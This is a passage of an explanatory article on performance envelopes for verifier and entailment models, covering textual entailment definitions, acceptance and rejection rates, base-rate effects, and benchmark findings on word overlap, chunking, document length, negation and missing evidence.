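# Performance envelopes of entailment and verifier models inside larger AI systems

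## What verifiers do and what a performance envelope states

Many systems built on language models contain a verifier, a second model or program that accepts or rejects the first model's output. For example, a search assistant drafts an answer from a set of documents, and a smaller model compares each sentence of the draft with those documents before the user sees it. During training, a model produces many solutions to a maths problem, and a script compares each final answer with the answer key.

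Verifier errors cluster on certain kinds of input. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports on a verifier that rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. An average over all the problems would describe neither group. A performance envelope is more useful because it specifies a set of inputs and conditions, the error bound that holds within it, and the confidence in that bound. The verifier may still be right outside the envelope, but nobody has shown how often.

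### Textual entailment, logic and truth

Much of verification is checking whether one piece of text supports another, and an entailment model is a verifier that does this. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised a shared task on entailment for PASCAL, a European research network. Their working definition, in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), was that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text. For example, a sentence about a politician visiting Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the wording that became standard, that a human reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The task is also called natural language inference (NLI), often with three labels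 for whether the text entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A system that only accepts or rejects has to combine the last two labels.

Logical entailment differs from textual entailment. A text logically entails a claim when the text cannot be true while the claim is false. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of textual entailment without logical entailment. "Most of the passengers survived" textually entails that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone lived would have written so. It does not logically entail this, since the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. A text can also logically entail a claim without textually entailing it. A set of axioms logically entails all its theorems, but a page listing the axioms is useless to someone who asks whether a hard theorem holds.

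One statement can entail another even when both are false. For example, "the moon is made of green cheese" entails "the moon is made of cheese", so an entailment model that accepts this pair has made no error. A system with a flawless entailment model can therefore still pass false claims to its users if the documents are wrong.

The definition of entailment determines what counts as a verifier error. Under the "most likely true" wording, a text saying that a man entered a raffle with a million tickets entails that he lost. Korman and colleagues think this is wrong, since the text leaves open who won, and they propose that a reader must be justified in inferring the claim itself, not just its high probability. They also make entailment depend on the reader. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" supports the same statement about FeSO₄·7H₂O for a chemist but not for most other people. Extra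 text can also remove an entailment. A story that reads "And the tree was happy" supports the claim that the tree was happy until the next sentence, "But not really." A verifier's measured error rate therefore depends on the labelling rule, whose reading the labels reflect, and how much of the document the verifier receives.

### Kinds of verifier and where they sit

The simplest kind of verifier is the entailment classifier, which takes a text and a claim and returns a label or score for whether the text supports the claim. Document-grounded fact-checkers do the same with longer evidence and claims written by a model. *VERDI* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the checker receives a document and a generated claim, writes a step-by-step analysis, and ends with a binary verdict. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a verifier. Judges can also assess much more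 than whether a document supports a claim, such as whether a reply is relevant or has the right tone.

Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference. They extract the answer, normalise it and test for equivalence using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. Crude checkers miss paraphrases, such as "2 hours" for "120 minutes", an example from *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025). If the output is a program, a checker can run it against tests.

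Step-by-step reasoning checkers, or process reward models, score each step of a solution instead of its final answer. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so many developers generate the labels automatically. In the method V and colleagues describe, a step counts as correct if a language model can reach the right final answer from it within a fixed number of tries. The label shows whether the model can still reach the answer from that step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is valid.

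One project can easily use several verifiers. For example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a setup with exact string matching for one group of datasets, a maths-equivalence program for another, code execution for a third, and a small Llama model as judge for the rest. The same verifiers supply the rewards in training and the scores in evaluation, so an error in one of them would affect both the model and the measurement of the model.

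Rule-based answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, while model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. But Gupta and Joshi find exceptions to both tendencies, and conclude that what a verifier tests and who built it predict the direction of its errors better than its type does.

Verifiers sit at different points in a system, and the cost of an error depends on the point:

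- **Filtering retrieved answers.** The 2005 organisers already had this use in mind. A question-answering system turns a question and a candidate answer into a statement, such as "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister", and keeps the answer if the retrieved passage entails the statement. A false acceptance puts one unsupported answer in front of one user.
- **Choosing among samples.** The model generates many candidate solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the best-scoring one. Here the verifier faces the most persuasive of many wrong answers.
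- **Giving rewards in training.** The verifier gives each sampled response a reward of 0 or 1, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi note that this amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, wrong answers included.
- **Routing cases to people.** Accepted outputs go straight through and the others go to a reviewer. A false rejection costs some of the reviewer's time, while a false acceptance is a mistake that no person looks at.

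Verifiers also check material longer than a single answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies one to whole trajectories of agents (models that act over many steps) in tool use, coding, robotics and medical decisions.

### Four outcomes, and why one accuracy figure is not enough

Each verdict on an output has one of four outcomes.

| | Output is good | Output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | true acceptance | false acceptance |
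| Verifier rejects | false rejection | true rejection |

The true acceptance rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts. The false acceptance rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and the true rejection rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR. "Positive" means "accept" throughout. Many safety papers instead treat a violation as the positive, so their figures need converting before any comparison. The base rate, written π below, is the share of outputs reaching the verifier that are good.

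The number that usually matters to someone relying on a verifier is the share of accepted outputs that are bad. It depends on all three quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\text{TPR}\,\pi+\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}$$

Take a verifier with a true acceptance rate of 95% and a false acceptance rate of 20%, and give it 1,000 claims.

| | 90% of claims good | 50% good | 10% good |
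|---|---|---|---|
| Good claims accepted | 855 | 475 | 95 |
| Bad claims accepted | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| Good claims rejected | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Bad claims rejected | 80 | 400 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Accepted claims that are bad | 2.3% | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| Rejected claims that are good | 36.0% | 5.9% | 0.7% |

All three columns describe the same verifier. When most claims are good, its acceptances are trustworthy but more than a third of its rejections are mistakes. The reverse is true when most claims are bad. Accuracy changes much less than the reliability of acceptances or rejections, so it reveals little about this change. A verifier that accepted every claim without checking it would still be 90% accurate in the first column.

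Choosing a verifier by accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Meta, compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which violated a policy. Converted to make acceptance the positive class, its results show that the first judge accepted 784 of the 917 acceptable responses and 20 of the 83 violations, while the second accepted 848 and 36. Because acceptable responses were so common, the second judge had higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, even though it let through nearly twice as many violations.

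Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the true acceptance rate and the true rejection rate, which favours the first judge by 0.81 to 0.75. The Youden index, J = TPR − FPR, carries the same information and is zero when the verdicts are uninformative. If a verifier makes errors at the same rates on two models' outputs, the difference between the models' acceptance rates equals the true difference in their share of good outputs multiplied by J. The verifier in the table has a J of 0.75, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5 points.

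But J is still too coarse for acting on individual verdicts. A verifier that accepts 80% of good claims and 5% of bad ones has the same J, 0.75, as one that accepts 95% and 20%. When half the claims are good, 5.9% of what the first verifier accepts is bad, compared with 17.4% for the second. However, the first rejects 100 of 500 good claims, while the second rejects only 25. Which is better depends on where the verifier sits in the system, so an envelope has to give either both rates or the error rate among accepted outputs together with the base rate.

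In the 2005 PASCAL entailment dataset, half the pairs were entailments and half were not, and annotators had chosen the pairs partly for difficulty. The organisers cautioned that results on such data "do not predict directly the performance figures within a particular application".

### The parts of an envelope

Suppose a company checks a support assistant's answers against its product manuals. An envelope for the verifier might read as follows (the case is invented). *Verifier version 3 with prompt 12. English claims of up to 40 words, from the current assistant, each with a manual passage of up to 2,000 words. Between 85% and 95% of claims good. At most 4% of accepted claims unsupported, with 95% confidence. Everything else goes to a person.*

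The version and prompt come first because small changes to them can have large effects. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a statement that "a standard maths checker" was used. The same caution applies to a judge whose provider updates the model behind it.

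The input region has to be narrow enough for one error rate to describe it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) makes this argument for perception software in vehicles. It splits operating conditions by rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, and gives each of the eight combinations a separate guarantee. A single failure rate would hide a detector's poor performance in heavy rain. For a text verifier, the divisions might be language, subject, document length and difficulty. Finer divisions are more informative, but each one needs its own labelled examples.

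The region that a performance envelope covers should also specify which model produced the outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) singles out the rate at which a verifier accepts actual errors by the worker, the model being checked. Errors that researchers invent for a test may be much easier to catch. If the worker and verifier rely on the same outdated source, the verifier will accept the errors that source causes.

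The base rate, here the share of claims that are good, is the easiest part of an envelope to leave out. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 95% of good claims and 20% of bad ones. When 85% of claims are good, 3.6% of its acceptances are bad, which is within the invented 4% bound. If a new version of the assistant lowers the share of good claims to 80%, 5.0% of acceptances are bad and the envelope no longer holds, even though the verifier has not changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point using the operational profile, a software engineering term for the probability distribution of demands and conditions in use. Two people can run the same program and meet failures at different rates because they make different demands on it.

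The error bound and the confidence are easy to run together. The bound describes the verifier, and the confidence describes the evidence. In symbols, for a verifier *v*, a region *R* and a range of base rates Π, the envelope states

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{error}(v,R,\pi)\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \pi\in\Pi\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where ε is the bound, 1 − δ is the confidence, and the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, the labelled examples behind the estimate. In the invented case ε is 4% and δ is 5%. A hundred labelled claims and ten thousand may give the same estimated error, but they support very different bounds. Getting from labels to a bound is a statistical problem of its own, and harder when the labels contain mistakes.

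The last part of the envelope states what the system does with cases outside it, such as abstaining, calling a stronger verifier or sending the case to a person. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives evidence against asking a language model what the verifier can handle. On rules from a deployed credit agent, every model tested shifted towards treating criteria that need judgement as ones a verifier could check. Only 24 criteria in the sample needed judgement, so the direction of the error is much better established than its size. An envelope also needs an expiry condition. Zhao asks for versioned claims that state when a change in the service, its use or its measurement calls for reassessment.

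### Where the idea comes from

In aviation, the flight envelope, or performance envelope, is the range of airspeed, load factor and altitude within which an aircraft design can fly. Test programmes use the term more narrowly, for the part of that range that test flights have already demonstrated. This narrower sense applies to verifiers. Modern fly-by-wire aircraft add envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take the aircraft past its limits. A verifier that abstains on unfamiliar inputs is a rough counterpart. The analogy weakens because no agreed set of measurements locates a claim and a document within an envelope the way instrument readings of airspeed and altitude locate an aircraft.

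The operational design domain (ODD) used in automated driving is a closer analogue. It is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so the ODD sets the boundary within which tests must cover the essential ones.

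In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most AI audits examine general properties of a system without specifying where it will operate, which makes risk assessment intractable for general-purpose models because they have too many possible applications. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. The proposed domain covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces and components through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Each intended use gets its own assessment.

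This kind of ODD provides less information than a performance envelope. It records where a system is meant to work, and Khlaaf explicitly leaves the likelihood of failure to other methods. The two are complementary because testers can sample from a declared domain. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using ODDs this way for military agents, but notes that the transfer from driving still has limitations to overcome.

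"Performance envelope" is not a standard term for verifiers, and related terms vary in meaning. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" as the declared acceptable range of a system's behaviours, without including an error bound. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) defines a "competence envelope" as the operating conditions under which both a model's predictions and its explanations meet set bounds. The paper proves that output testing alone can miss a hidden defect by constructing two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input feature. Because that feature never appears in the test data, the models score identically on every output test, but they diverge when the feature appears in use. This proves that such features can exist, but not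 that they are common. For a verifier, it means that a bound measured within one region of inputs does not guarantee performance outside that region.

Most of the relevant work uses terms other than "performance envelope". In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer, and researchers report both coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, and selective risk, the error rate among those verdicts. Conformal methods use a calibration set to give statistical guarantees, which usually assume that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unusual but doesn't estimate how reliable the verdict on it would be. An "applicability domain" or "model card" describes where a model should work, normally without a guarantee. The usual term is "judge reliability" in studies of judges and "verifier noise" in studies of training with automatic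 rewards.

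## Where entailment models and grounded fact-checkers are reliable

Verifier benchmarks usually produce one average score. To map where a verifier is reliable, researchers group the same test inputs by a measurable property, such as document length, and calculate the true and false acceptance rates for each group. The verifier's performance envelope can include groups with a high true acceptance rate and a low false acceptance rate.

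A system can use document length to decide whether to trust a verifier's verdict, because it can count the words beforehand. It can't use the type of error in a claim this way, because it would need to identify the error first, which is the verifier's job.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, an early test set for finding where entailment models are reliable. They suspected that these models were accepting any hypothesis whose words all occur in the text. A model with this shortcut correctly accepts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But it will also accept the same hypothesis when the text is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail it.

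The shortcut works well on ordinary training data. In MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, it gives the right label for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for only 261. In 133 of the examples it gets wrong, the text contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model could get these right by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, without learning anything about word order.

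McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of them entailments and half not. The templates covered word overlap and two narrower shortcuts: accepting any unbroken run of words from the text, and accepting any complete clause in it. The four models they tested, including BERT, one of the best at the time, were trained on MNLI and scored well on its ordinary test. On HANS they accepted nearly every true entailment, but they also accepted more than 90% of the non-entailments in most groups. BERT rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% of pairs that swapped subject and object.

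Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, so they were not a fixed limit of the models. HANS results can't be used to estimate the error rate of any real system, because the test sentences come from templates and few real claims look like them. The property HANS tests is still worth measuring on real claims.

### MiniCheck and LLM-AggreFact

Checking a language model's answer is harder than comparing two short sentences, because one sentence of the answer may contain several facts, and each may depend on several parts of a long document. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary saying that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert disagreed about labour but accepted the point about weather. A verifier therefore has to find a single error in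 a mostly correct summary.

The MiniCheck project trained small models on synthetic examples of this problem. One method starts with a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 breaks the claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences and another that omits one of them. The full document supports the claim and the shortened one usually doesn't, and GPT-4 checks this. The other method starts with real documents, summarises parts of them, and deletes sentences one at a time to see which facts lose their support. Both methods pair claims with nearly identical documents that have opposite labels, so a model can't learn the labels from the topic or the general wording.

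A model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's overall accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. It was trained on about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

LLM-AggreFact is a benchmark for comparing verifiers, built from ten existing datasets and later expanded to eleven. Each item contains a document, a claim and a human label. The documents include news, interviews, meetings, web pages and Wikipedia sources, and language models wrote most of the claims. Nobody inserted errors on purpose, so the benchmark is a better guide to real use than HANS. Its leaderboard ranks verifiers by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets.

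*GauntletScore* (November 2026) reported an average of 79.5%, level with the best published checkers. Its scores range from 90.6% on REVEAL, a dataset of statements by older language models, to 60.0% on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions written by experts. Guessing would give 50%. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) had measured an average of 77.4% for the best checker they tested, and also 60.0% on ExpertQA. They used the validation half of the benchmark and *GauntletScore* used the test half, so small differences mean little. Still, nearly two years of work seems to have added about two points to the average and nothing on ExpertQA, though wrong labels may be part of what limits the scores there.

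Improvements can also be uneven across datasets. The full GauntletScore system scored 9.3 points higher than one of its reader models alone on a set of news summaries, but 3.9 points lower on WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims and their cited sources. A team checking Wikipedia citations would do better with the reader model alone, even though its average score is lower.

### Equal scores with opposite errors

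Godbole and Jia tested five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact. Two were judges, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three were MiniCheck fact-checkers, the largest being Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They split one of the eleven datasets into its four original parts, making 14 in all. The table shows some of their results, with both acceptance rates.

| Dataset | Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
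|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 46.9% | 60.8% |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 33.2% | 60.0% |
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | GPT-4-turbo | 96.3% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.9% | 37.3% | 68.8% |
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 94.0% | 69.5% | 62.3% |
| ChatGPT responses (FactCheck-GPT) | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 64.7% | 9.3% | 77.7% |

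On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B have almost the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo more often accepts unsupported claims and the MiniCheck model more often rejects supported ones. The same pattern appears on the interview summaries, where the lowest error rate of any summarising system is 18.6% by human labels, 6.3% by GPT-4-turbo's verdicts and 29.7% by MiniCheck-RoBERTa's. GPT-4-turbo therefore makes the task look nearly solved, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa makes it look much harder than it is.

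Neither verifier is much use on ExpertQA. If 80% of the claims are supported, which is typical of the systems in the dataset, the rates in the table imply that 14.6% of the claims GPT-4-turbo accepts would be unsupported, and 13.5% of those the MiniCheck model accepts, compared with 20% if every claim were accepted unchecked. At least 70% of the claims each verifier rejects would in fact be supported. A performance envelope with any reasonable error bound would have to exclude inputs like these.

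A single verifier's error rates also vary widely between datasets. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 9.3% of unsupported claims in one dataset and 69.5% in another. Its true acceptance rate and true rejection rate were more than 20 points apart on 7 of the 14 datasets, and the same was true of GPT-4-turbo. The two verifiers often rejected different claims. On five datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

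A verifier's false rejection rate also depends on which model wrote the claims. In one set of answers to search questions, human annotators found 0.6% of GPT-4's sentences and 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's unsupported. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 4.3% of GPT-4's sentences and 26.2% of Llama's. It therefore wrongly rejected at least 23% of Llama's supported sentences, even if it caught every real error, but at most 4.3% of GPT-4's. A false rejection rate measured on one model's answers would be badly wrong for the other's, even though the questions, documents and verifier were the same.

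These errors affect comparisons between systems. On eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4-turbo's verdicts disagreed with the human labels on whether two systems differed significantly for 26% of pairs. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the figure was 20%. Neither verifier reversed the order of two systems that differed significantly according to the human labels.

Godbole and Jia then tried to correct the estimated error rates using labelled claims from one system. They adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's acceptance threshold until its estimate for that system was right, then applied the new threshold to five other systems. On the search questions, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the average error to 20.2 points. Even after a successful correction, the estimated rate can be right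 while many individual verdicts are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in the estimate.

### Copied wording, paraphrase and split evidence

To explain the differences, Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how much wording they shared with the document. They measured this with ROUGE-2 precision, the fraction of the claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the document. They grouped the datasets by task and divided the claims in each group into five bands.

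The verifiers were much more likely to accept unsupported claims when those claims copied the document's wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high word overlap. They were also less likely to accept supported claims that shared little wording with the document. A system that paraphrases well will therefore look less accurate than one that copies.

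This is a milder form of the HANS pattern, since catching half of the wrong claims is far better than catching under 10%, and it appears in errors made by real systems. The evidence about the cause is weaker, however, because HANS changed only the order of the words. In the real data, a wrong claim that mostly copies the document probably contains a smaller mistake than one that doesn't, so it might be hard for any verifier to catch. The cause matters less than the pattern for an envelope, since a system can compute the overlap for every new claim and treat the highest and lowest bands differently.

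Splitting a document into chunks causes a different error. Many verifiers can read only a few hundred words at once, so they check the claim against each chunk and accept it if any chunk supports it. For a document *d* with chunks *d*⁽¹⁾ to *d*⁽ᴷ⁾ and a claim *c*, the verdict is

$$A(d,c)=\max_{k} A(d^{(k)},c)$$

with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Suppose one page of a report says who won an election and a later page says that the new mayor opened a bridge. No single chunk supports a claim that names the person who opened the bridge, so even a verifier that judged every chunk perfectly would reject it.

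Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B can read long documents whole, so Godbole and Jia could isolate the effect of splitting them into chunks. On WiCE documents of more than 500 words, splitting lowered the true acceptance rate from 84.4% to 63.3% and the false acceptance rate from 13.5% to 9.4%. In a dataset of answers from search engines, the true acceptance rate barely changed, from 90.3% to 89.9%, presumably because the evidence there is more often in one place.

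Godbole and Jia also found a simple sign that chunking a document may change the verdict. They measured a claim's overlap with the whole document and subtracted its overlap with the best single chunk. When the difference was positive, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from acceptance to rejection on 8 of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% changed from rejection to acceptance. The calculation needs no labels, so a system could use it to decide which claims to send to a verifier with a longer context window.

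### Task and answer length

A verifier's reliability can depend as much on the task as on the model. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters on three tasks from HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong answers, dialogue replies and summaries. They set a separate threshold for each task by maximising the Youden index on held-out data. Because their figures count a detected hallucination as the positive, the rates below are converted from their precision, recall and accuracy.

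| Task | Faithful outputs accepted | Hallucinated outputs accepted | Youden index | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | about 91% | 38% | 0.53 | 0.795 |
| Dialogue | about 50% | 22% | 0.28 | 0.713 |
| Summarisation | about 40% | 29% | 0.11 | 0.567 |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random hallucinated output as more likely to be hallucinated than a random faithful one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing would score 0.5. By either measure, the classifier is fairly informative for short answers and close to useless for summaries.

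Much of the trouble with summaries came from the set-up. The classifier received only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had 3,458. The AUC rose to 0.629 with 1,600 characters but fell to 0.577 with 3,200, because most inputs then exceeded the length the model was built for. Splitting each document into chunks and scoring every summary sentence against every chunk gave an AUC of 0.683 but took about twenty times the computation.

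Chunking helped here because the alternative was to discard most of the document, whereas it hurt in Godbole and Jia's test because it replaced reading the whole document.

Very short answers were a separate problem. On question answering, Faujdar and Kadvani found that the classifier wrongly rejected bare answers such as "two" or "Queen Margrethe II", and wrongly accepted fluent but false ones, such as an invented founding place for a company. "Two" isn't a statement, so it is hard to say that a passage entails it. Turning the question and answer into a full sentence, as the PASCAL organisers did in 2005, might fix this, but Faujdar and Kadvani didn't try it. They also didn't report error rates by answer length, so it is unclear how much answer length affected accuracy.

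In HaluEval's question-answering and dialogue tasks, ChatGPT's wrong outputs overlap with the source more than its right ones do, so overlap alone can be used to help detect errors there. A verifier tuned on such data could learn to treat copied wording as a sign of error, and would then reject many good claims in ordinary use.

### Document length

Most of these tests use documents of a few hundred or a few thousand words. *LongNovel* (2026) uses whole sections of novels in Chinese and English, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Its test set has 600 summaries, half faithful and half containing errors. Some errors come from models' own summaries and others from deliberate edits.

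| Judge | Faithful accepted, 16k | Faulty missed, 16k | Faithful accepted, 100k | Faulty missed, 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 25% | 66% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 93% | 42% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 23% | 70% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 84% | 27% | 84% | 18% |

Longer texts affect these judges differently. As the text grew, DeepSeek-v3 accepted more summaries, both faithful and faulty, while GPT-5.2 rejected more faithful ones and DeepSeek-v4-flash did not get worse. At 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 had the same balanced accuracy, 0.67, but DeepSeek-v3 missed twice as many faulty summaries.

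The greatest length had only 100 summaries, so the results there are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy runs from 0.58 to 0.76, so its fall from 0.755 at the shortest length could be partly chance. The share of errors that DeepSeek-v3 missed rose from 42% (42 of 100) to 64% (32 of 50), which is harder to attribute to chance.

MiniCheck-7B was far outside its range. Even at 16,000 tokens, it accepted 98% of both the faithful and the faulty summaries, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart. The synthetic documents used to train the original MiniCheck models averaged under 200 words, and the claims under 20. Users couldn't learn about this limitation from a good LLM-AggreFact score.

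Training can extend the range of input lengths a verifier can handle. Training on LongNovel examples raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.48 to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens, although no training example was longer than about 32,000 tokens. The trained model accepted 98% of the faithful summaries but also accepted 46% of the faulty ones, so it would suit a system that can tolerate false acceptances better than false rejections.

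The prompt can matter more than the length of the text. At 64,000 tokens, putting the summary before the novel instead of after it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.40. *LongNovel* also tests a method that checks small pieces of the summary against retrieved parts of the novel and requires every piece to pass. GPT-5.2 did about as well with this method as with the full text. But at 100,000 tokens, the share of faithful summaries that DeepSeek-v3 accepted fell from 98% to 8%, because wrongly rejecting any one piece meant rejecting the whole summary.

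### Kinds of error

Verifiers detect wrong details more often than wrong connections between events. In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of numerical errors but only 36% of errors in the order of events. Causal errors were also among the hardest for all the models tested to detect.

*InFi-Check* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which correctly categorized 90% of semantic errors, such as wrong details, but 51% of discourse errors, which concern how statements relate to each other. These scores required GPT-4o to name the error as well as notice it. It rejected 88% of all the faulty texts, so it must have rejected many discourse errors under the wrong name, and the gap between the two error types is smaller when only rejection is counted. A model trained for the task categorized 91% of the discourse errors correctly.

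A system can sort incoming claims by content and send those about causes or sequences to a stronger verifier, although it can't sort them by the kind of error they contain.

### Negation

In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested how adding "not" to a claim affects four small open models, with four to eight billion parameters, used as judges. They had GPT-4o add a single "not" to texts from three existing datasets, so that faithful statements became false and false ones became faithful. They kept 1,950 pairs after automatic and manual checks.

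On the HaluEval part, negation cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 74% to 51% and Mistral-7B's from 63% to 51%. Mistral-7B's errors were mostly false rejections. It accepted only 39 of 600 faithful negated statements and 22 of 600 unfaithful ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 186 faithful and 178 unfaithful statements, so its verdicts were little better than chance. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, leaving accuracy between 46% and 54%.

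Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. Suppose a passage doesn't mention a singer's second job, and a wrong answer calls the singer a chef. "The singer is not a chef" may be true, but the passage doesn't support it, so a verifier that uses only the passage should reject it. Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for statements that agree with real-world facts, which is a looser standard than support from a document. The result is still a good reason to test negated claims separately, especially with small judges, but it doesn't show that the large judges of 2026 have the same weakness.

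### Missing evidence

Retrieval often finds only part of the evidence a claim needs. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 1,625 claims that each depend on several pieces of evidence, supplying either all of the pieces or only some. A verifier should accept a claim when it has all the evidence and reject it when some is missing. Each cell below gives the share of claims accepted with complete evidence, then the share accepted with incomplete evidence.

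| Verifier | EntailmentBank (school science) | WiCE (Wikipedia) | HotpotQA (linked facts) | MuSiQue (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (NLI-xlarge) | 87% / 21% | 55% / 4% | 82% / 10% | 48% / 5% |
| GPT-4o | 97% / 66% | 68% / 15% | 82% / 25% | 48% / 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% / 83% | 83% / 33% | 87% / 35% | 48% / 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% / 32% | 44% / 3% | 67% / 5% | 31% / 2% |

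Cheng and colleagues conclude that judges fill gaps in the evidence with background knowledge, whereas entailment classifiers are more conservative. HotpotQA and MuSiQue give the cleanest comparison, because GPT-4o and the classifier accepted the same share of claims when the evidence was complete. When pieces were missing, GPT-4o accepted two to three times as many claims as the classifier. But one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at least as strict as the classifier on three of the four datasets, and rejected many supported claims as a result.

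The most dramatic figures, from EntailmentBank, are also the most doubtful. One of its claims is that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer, and one of the required pieces of evidence is that a hemisphere is a kind of place. Most people would accept the claim without being told that. The PASCAL definition of entailment is based on what a reader would typically infer, so under that definition some of these "false acceptances" are correct. But the omission of common-sense facts can't explain all of them, because GPT-4o still accepted 46% of the EntailmentBank claims when Cheng and colleagues drew the evidence at random from a pool of mostly distracting sentences.

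Adding irrelevant sentences to complete evidence did much less harm. GPT-4o's acceptance rate changed by five points or less on every dataset. But one entailment classifier's acceptance rate fell from 44% to 27% on MuSiQue, so developers who retrieve extra text to avoid gaps should test whether their verifier can tolerate it.

A verifier cannot directly measure whether evidence is missing without the full set of evidence to compare against. In practice, users choose between a judge that accepts more claims, including some for which it fills gaps in the evidence from memory, and a stricter model that rejects more supported claims. Users who need the answer to come from the document, as in legal or medical work, have good reason to prefer the stricter model.

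### The properties side by side

The sizes below come from different verifiers and datasets, so they can't be ranked against each other or added together.

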